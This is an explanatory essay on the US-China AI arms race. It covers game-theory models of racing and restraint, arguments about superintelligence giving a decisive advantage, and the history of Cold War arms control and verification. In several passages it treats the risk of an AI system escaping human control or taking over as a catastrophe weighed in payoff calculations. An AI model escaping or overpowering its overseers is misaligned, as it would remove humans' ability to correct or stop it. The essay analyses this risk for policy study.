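# Can arms-control treaties or open release prevent an AI arms race between great powers?

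## What is the AI arms race, and why do rivals race?

The AI arms race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to military use. An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up capability mainly because the other does. Scholars dispute whether the contest over AI fits that definition, but many politicians assume it does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a crash programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that produced the first atomic bombs. President Donald Trump has since proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

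Many people in both countries fear that the competition pushes each side into risks it would otherwise avoid, such as skimping on safety work or handing military decisions to software. Two remedies are often proposed. One is arms control, in which rivals agree to limit what they build, test, deploy or use, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. The other is open release, in which leading developers publish their models so that nobody gains from a secret lead. Whether either could work depends a good deal on why the rivals race.

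### Basic terms

The systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training creates a model by having computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or pick out a vehicle in a drone's video feed. Compute is the computing work that training and inference require, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two powers.

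A model's weights matter politically because they are stored in a file that a spy can copy, and whoever has the file can run and alter the model. Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. A fully open-source release also includes the code and the training data.

Developers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Nobody knows when either will arrive, and a few researchers maintain that AGI is already here. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have shortened quickly since then and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

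### Two contests under one name

The term "AI arms race" covers several races. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that states, companies and individual researchers all compete, each with different incentives. The analysts Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China alone. For arms control, the most important distinction is between the race to field military AI and the race to build the most capable general models.

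Military AI is already in use, most visibly in Ukraine. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, and that manufacturers in direct contact with front-line units revise their products within weeks. He says armies hand more of the work to software because no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and a defender facing 10,000 incoming drones has no time to think. Cheap onboard chips also let a drone carry on when jamming cuts its radio link.

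Ferguson argues that military power, nuclear weapons aside, will come to depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data from real combat, and the political ability to adopt new weapons despite entrenched interests. China leads in drone factories but has little combat data because it has fought no war since 1979. Ferguson compares China's expected output of 8 to 15 million drones this year with an American plan to raise military production to 300,000 by 2027. The comparison is loose, since the Chinese figure seems to include civilian drones. His essay also argues for Western rearmament and relies partly on Ukrainian officials' own counts. Still, this contest depends far more on mass production and quick adaptation than on who owns the best general AI model.

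Rivals need compute, capital and scarce research talent to build general models. They are competing for a system that can do almost any intellectual work, including research on better AI. If AI systems can improve their successors, each advance might speed up the next in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of months could become very large. Rivals also compete for economic gains. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, and they list influence over technical standards and access to new markets among the rewards for being first. Governments have therefore used export controls, investment restrictions and industrial policy to help their own firms and hold back their rivals'.

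The two contests overlap because a general model has no fixed purpose. The same system can look for software flaws to repair them or to break in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A foreign analyst looking at a new data centre cannot readily tell which use it will serve.

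### The security dilemma

That difficulty worsens the security dilemma, an old problem in international politics that Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour becomes less safe and arms in reply, which convinces the first state that it was right to worry. This cycle can start even if neither government wants a war. It speeds up when states cannot tell whether each other's preparations are defensive or offensive. For example, a fortress cannot move to threaten a distant state, but a tank division could be meant either to defend a border or to invade across it.

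AI looks much more like the tank division. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model to find weaknesses in American networks so that engineers can fix them. Chinese officials will see a tool that can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and they will learn little from American assurances about its purpose.

AI capability is also harder to measure than planes and missiles, which satellites can photograph, and this makes matters worse. Rendall and colleagues describe present methods of assessing it as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win. They could also misjudge who is gaining. States that expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war before it could do so, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House essays, stresses that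 the belief is enough. Leaders who feared that a rival was about to use AI to disarm their nuclear forces might attack even if no AI could ever do that.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The security dilemma explains the pressure to race, but it doesn't settle whether the rivals could stop if they trusted each other. Researchers are split between two simple models of that question, both from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice.

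In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Trust doesn't help, because a government that knew its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. A treaty would have to change the incentives, for instance by attaching heavy penalties to cheating. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to hold back. Some writers call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but who will each chase a rabbit if they suspect the others are about to. In this game, either restraint or racing is stable once both sides expect it.

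An example with invented numbers shows how one game turns into the other. In it, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, and mutual racing is worth 2. A side that races alone gets 4, and the side it leaves behind gets 0. Any racing, by one side or both, also carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe, such as a war or an AI system that escapes everyone's control, which is worth −6 to both. Racing alone therefore yields 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −6 with probability *p*, for an expected value of 4 − 10*p*. The other payoffs that involve racing are calculated the same way.

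| Outcome for one side (illustration) | Expected value | At *p* = 5% | At *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − 10*p* | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 − 8*p* | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −6*p* | −0.3 | −1.2 |

At a 5 per cent risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats restraint whether the rival holds back (3.5 against 3) or races (1.6 against −0.3), so even certainty that the rival will hold back is no reason to stop. Once the risk *p* exceeds 10 per cent, racing against a rival that holds back yields 4 − 10*p*, which is less than 3, and restraint becomes the best reply to restraint.

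Racing is still the best reply to racing, though, so the choice now depends on how confident a side is that its rival will hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, then in the 20 per cent column restraint is worth 3*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 2*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 1.6/2.6, so a side should hold back only if it is at least about 62 per cent confident that the other will. At a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would need only 20 per cent confidence.

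*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to show that the point at which the game changes depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win, but not on how bad it is to lose. Likewise, the 10 per cent threshold above does not depend on the 0 assigned to being left behind. That value does affect the confidence a government needs. If being left behind were worth −4 instead of 0, the required confidence at a 20 per cent risk would rise from 62 to about 83 per cent. Fear of losing therefore does not make restraint irrational, but it makes any agreement more fragile and raises the standard of proof that each side will want from the other.

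The value of *p* that matters in practice is the one decision-makers believe. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and other heads of Western laboratories accept that it is above zero. The post concludes that cooperation should be possible on the industry's own estimates. That seems too quick, because company heads do not sign treaties. President Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though how much that signifies is unclear, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. Two governments that believed the risk was 2 per cent would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if all their researchers disagreed.

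### The case for racing, and the Manhattan Trap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military and economic advantage, so that a country a few months behind might be "permanently left behind". He thinks a treaty would be unstable because a state could too easily leave or break it and reach the forbidden capability before others could respond. He also argues that a comfortable American lead would be good for safety, since the United States could use part of it to make its systems safe.

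Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the LessWrong post quotes at length, also contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without firing it, and its rival can keep a bomb in reserve for retaliation. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so the side that held back has nothing to retaliate with.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the most direct reply, accepts these premises but denies that racing follows from them. It starts from the two assumptions that the case for racing needs: superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. According to the paper, a decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because a gradual gain would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to defeat a nuclear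 deterrent, because otherwise a nuclear power could still threaten retaliation. On these assumptions, the paper argues, a racing state faces three barriers in succession.

The first danger of racing is war. If China's leaders believe that an American project will leave them defenceless, they have good reason to attack its data centres before it is finished, perhaps with cyber operations or a limited conventional strike. They would have no such reason if they did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States could try to hide the project, but construction and power use on that scale are hard to hide. China might also decide not to attack because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage would not remove the danger either, because stealing the model's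 weights would erase the American lead, and failing to steal them would leave China with only force.

A state that got past this barrier would have to control a system able to overpower every other military on earth. The paper takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argues that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the racers' own assumptions are right. A sudden leap in capability would leave the least time to adapt control methods, and competition would draw researchers away from that work.

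The last barrier is domestic. Whichever company, agency or official controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners, so an American project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the situation is a trust dilemma. Their payoff table gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side left behind gets 0. They stress that trust need not be complete, because the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between the two stable outcomes widens. The payoffs they chose make the threshold very low, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

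The same paper also gives an example in which American leaders would choose to build a superintelligence. They see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The argument is also weaker for leaders who believe that a superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage but think it will be easy to control. The danger of war still applies to them, but much of the rest of the argument does not.

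Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and that it would then choose to spend its lead on safety. James Fearon, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts a premise that both sides share, that AGI could deliver a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence. He argues that nobody could test such a system under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and computers cut off from any network. If he is right, a nuclear power can survive coming second, which weakens the case for racing whatever the risks and for striking first.

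### What the formal models add

Abraham and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion. In their basic model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both accelerate, though each would be better off if both slowed down. When the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still accelerate. The model depends heavily on the assumption that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI, so they can slow down but not stop. In later work for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate and fall on everyone, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

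A pause is an option in the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The catastrophe can cost far more than victory is worth, and one state may be ahead of the other. Four situations result:

- Harmony, in which both sides pause whatever the other does.
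- Trust, which is the assurance game.
- Preemption, in which both race.
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, races on.

The last of these doesn't appear in any example with two equal players, but it is a real worry for a country in the lead. Pausing might be the leader's best choice and still not stop the race.

In their formulas, the decision to race also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If two rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, both race when they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the assurance game, and above that each would pause even if the other did not. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Anything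 that makes second place more bearable therefore makes restraint easier, which is a large part of why theorists are interested in open release.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Readers can check its algebra, but its claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is weaker, since it relies mostly on declarations, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, before the present American administration took office. The paper also acknowledges that a state is not a single player. A party facing an election every four years may make choices that a patient and unified state would not.

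### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has argued for several years that it is a mistake to picture AI development as an arms race. She wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that somebody could in principle get ahead and win an arms race, but with AI the winner may be advanced AI itself. She compared humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, fearing that a clumsier neighbour will sprint first.

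Grace's later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), distinguishes what people do from what their incentives favor. In her example, chess champions may be playing furious chess, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments can hurry to build AI even though hurrying does not serve their selfish interests. She compares them to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has little reason to want a bigger horse just because a rival is pulling one in.

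This goes further than calling the race an assurance game, in which a government should still race if its rival does. If a second racer adds to the danger, racing may no longer be the best response. The invented numbers above held the risk at 20 per cent whether one side raced or both did. If a second racer pushed the risk above 40 per cent, mutual racing would be worth less than −1.2, the value of being left behind, and a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Whether real AI development works like this is an open question. Much depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the first superintelligence or from every hasty project.

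Grace also observes that the people racing may have different payoffs from the public. It may matter little to most citizens whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to the investors and researchers involved. Her argument does not show that going fast is a mistake, but it does mean that anyone who cites a race to justify risking other people's lives should explain the incentives, not just point out that others are racing.

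There is also factual doubt about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. American policy has also been inconsistent. Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government wholly committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

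There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials have reason to notice this, even though a company's plan is not a national strategy. The doubts also apply much less to drones and other military AI, where armies are clearly studying and responding to one another's weapons.

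A mistaken belief in a race can cause the same damage as a real race. In the illustration, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, American officials would need to see a 62 per cent chance of Chinese restraint to hold back. If they saw only an even chance, they would race, even if Beijing had fully intended to hold back. Seeing this, Beijing would have good reason to change its mind.

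## What did Cold War arms control achieve?

After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem that the United States and China now face over AI. Each might have accepted restraint, but neither could be confident that the other would keep to it. For more than four decades, their diplomats tried to write agreements that would give them that confidence. A few of the agreements capped or abolished whole types of weapon. Other attempts collapsed over details, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one treaty on an enormous scale. The results depended heavily on verification, the means by which one party checks whether another is complying.

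### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted a plan to prevent an arms race. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department sought advice from a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, contributed many of the panel's ideas.

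The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a system in which each country would run its own nuclear plants and inspectors would check that nobody made bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also do much of the work of making a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what each government intended, and every government would have reason to suspect the rest.

The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could do only work of little use for weapons, such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among the powers. A country could still attempt a breakout, which means breaking an agreement and reaching the forbidden capability before others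 can respond. But it would first have to openly seize the plants on its soil, and its rivals could then seize the plants on theirs.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

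Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and Baruch was asking him to abandon it and open his country to foreign officials while the Americans kept their bombs and expertise. American officials also had doubts about letting foreigners in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA report warning that freer inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also disclose more American secrets.

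### The test-ban talks

A military cannot easily rely on a bomb design that nobody has exploded, so a ban on all nuclear tests would slow the development of new weapons. American, British and Soviet negotiators began negotiating such a ban in 1958, amid public alarm about radioactive fallout. The talks stalled over underground tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

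*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Daley points out that the numbers of inspections proposed were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings by seismologists. Each extra inspection would give more assurance but also another opportunity for espionage.

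The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. In August 1963, weeks after agreeing to set up a hotline between their capitals, they joined Britain in a limited ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors to verify a ban. To check for the other kinds, each side relied on its own remote monitoring, which diplomats call national technical means and which needs no access to the other's territory. Each used aircraft to sample the air for fallout and satellites to look for flashes.

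Fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Weapons development continued. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Diplomats did not finish a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that the United States has not ratified the ban and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

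### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on their long-range nuclear forces but failed to reach an agreement. Eight years later, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed on something similar. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could photograph missile silos well enough that neither country needed inspectors on the other's soil.

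President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms-control agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The first froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet total was higher, but the agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States had a large lead.

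The second was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences because each side's security rested on its ability to retaliate. If one side built a good defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. The treaty allowed each country two defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Both agreements prohibited interference with the other side's monitoring satellites.

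SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit the number of warheads, which were hidden from them. This left a large gap, because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a design known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. By common estimates, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, to about 10,000, and the Soviet number passed 10,000 in the 1980s.

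The new missiles also made a first strike more tempting. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. A missile with ten warheads might destroy several missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first could come out ahead. The parties had limited what they could count, and they then competed in areas the limits did not cover.

The ABM Treaty did better, in that neither country built a nationwide missile defence. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, and the Soviet Union kept a modest one around Moscow. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against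 smaller nuclear powers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has much stricter terms than SALT I. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons at all. But it has no inspectors and requires no proof of compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

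American officials accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. Nixon had already renounced the country's biological weapons in 1969, on advice that they were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Satellites could not replace inspections, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes a vaccine.

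Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme it banned. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

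Members of the convention later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

### The INF Treaty and START I

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced large-scale inspection. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites, so each side needed inspectors on the ground.

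Coe and Vaynman describe how the negotiators nearly failed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing the Americans would use them to study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to US stealth technology and factories, and concluded they could not accept their own proposal.

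In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less inspection. Inspectors would watch one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Some cheating might escape notice, but not enough to matter. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that the army's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

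By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a new missile in the range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, cut the long-range weapons that SALT I had only frozen. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, when each had more than 10,000 warheads. It also closed much of the loophole created by missiles with multiple warheads, because the parties declared how many warheads each type of missile carried and inspectors could examine selected missiles to check that they carried no more. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the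 signing, but Russia and the United States completed the cuts by 2001, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the long-range weapons on their territory.

### What remains of the system

START I expired in 2009. Its main successor, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with frequent on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and NATO were helping Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

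New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Daryl Kimball, who argues for such limits in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), says that President Trump turned the offer down without trying to negotiate a replacement for the treaty.

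American officials say New START had become obsolete. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, who called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" and cited Russia's uncapped short-range weapons and China's build-up. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so the 1,700 figure doesn't necessarily mean that either country exceeded the limit. China has a little over 600 warheads but could have about 1,000 by 2030. It has long insisted that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

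The three countries have since agreed on very little. Trump raised arms control in Beijing in May 2026, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, his officials had already given Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three leaders set no limits and named no steps towards any. It also notes that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, which may or may not be significant.

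One day later, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three powers. But he also said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. Kimball is also unimpressed, because the same three powers, with Britain and France, have held regular nuclear discussions since 2010 without a tangible result.

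Some less ambitious arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out several Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental conflict, including advance notice of missile launches. China has a similar launch agreement with Russia but almost no such arrangements with the United States. The article suggests that all three might voluntarily keep to a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach soon, but warns that this promise could be unstable without verification.

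### The trade-off in monitoring

According to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why states reach so few arms-control agreements. A government that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side inspect, and with enough access the other side doesn't have to rely on trust. Fear of cheating doesn't explain why governments so seldom allow that access.

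They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side can exploit the information, and that these requirements often conflict. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. No agreement can work if any access that would expose cheating would also make an attack or an arms race more attractive to the inspecting side.

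Coe and Vaynman put this into a mathematical model. One state can arm secretly, and the other watches from outside. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement without inspections can hold when

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Together they determine the chance of exposure, because the model assumes a finished weapon soon becomes known. *S* is what both sides save when the agreement prevents an arms race or war, so it is the most the cheating side can lose. *G* is how much better off the cheating side would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of the programme.

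Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The right-hand side, the temptation to cheat, is then 4. If the rival's spies would detect only 10 per cent of programmes, the chance of exposure is 19 per cent and the expected loss is 1.9, so cheating is worthwhile. If satellites raise detection to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 8.2 and the agreement holds. The threshold is a detection rate of about 33 per cent. A state that cannot reach it with its own satellites and spies needs inspections, which bring the risk of exploitation.

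Iraq after 1991 is the clearest example outside the Cold War. Captured recordings show Saddam Hussein and his officials worrying that weapons inspections would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the misunderstanding contributed to the war of 2003.

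In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard and any competent spy could report it. They failed to limit aircraft because commercial factories could switch to making bombers, and because Britain would not admit inspectors who might discover how low its military stores were.

Most of the Cold War record fits the theory as well.

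| Agreement or proposal | Could a rival detect cheating from outside? | Inspections in force? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Poorly | No | Failed |
| Comprehensive test ban (to 1963) | Not reliably | No | Failed |
| Limited Test Ban (1963) | Yes | No | Largely kept |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) | Yes, for silos and large radars | No | Mostly kept, but warheads multiplied |
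| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Poorly | No | Soviet Union cheated massively |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Not reliably | Yes, until 2001 | All banned missiles destroyed, collapse in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Partly | Yes | Cuts completed by 2001 |

The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, as the theory implies for a deal with neither outside detection nor inspection. The United States could sign it because it had already given up the weapons, and the Soviet Union could sign because nobody would check, so signatures are a poor measure of whether a treaty restrains anyone. The American rejection of inspections in 2001 also closely fits the theory.

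Soviet military secrets did not become less sensitive between 1983 and the signing of the INF Treaty in 1987. The inspections became less intrusive, but after Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet leadership also reconsidered how much those secrets mattered. If the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who judges it, politics matters more than it does in the model. Coe and Vaynman maintain that domestic opposition to arms control is serious mainly because the trade-off is severe. But Vaynman has since given political change a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leadership or during unrest can make agreement possible. The evidence for the original theory is also thinner on the Soviet side, since Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain.

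### Desirability and feasibility

Monitoring matters only if states want restraint. Lamberth and Scharre therefore separate the desirability of an agreement from its feasibility in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, which includes its cruelty, its danger to civilians and its tendency to destabilise politics. Feasibility depends on whether the rules are clear, whether states can obey them and verify each other's compliance, and how many countries must take part.

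Lamberth and Scharre's main example of desirability is the difference between chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet states have largely banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are "not especially valuable".

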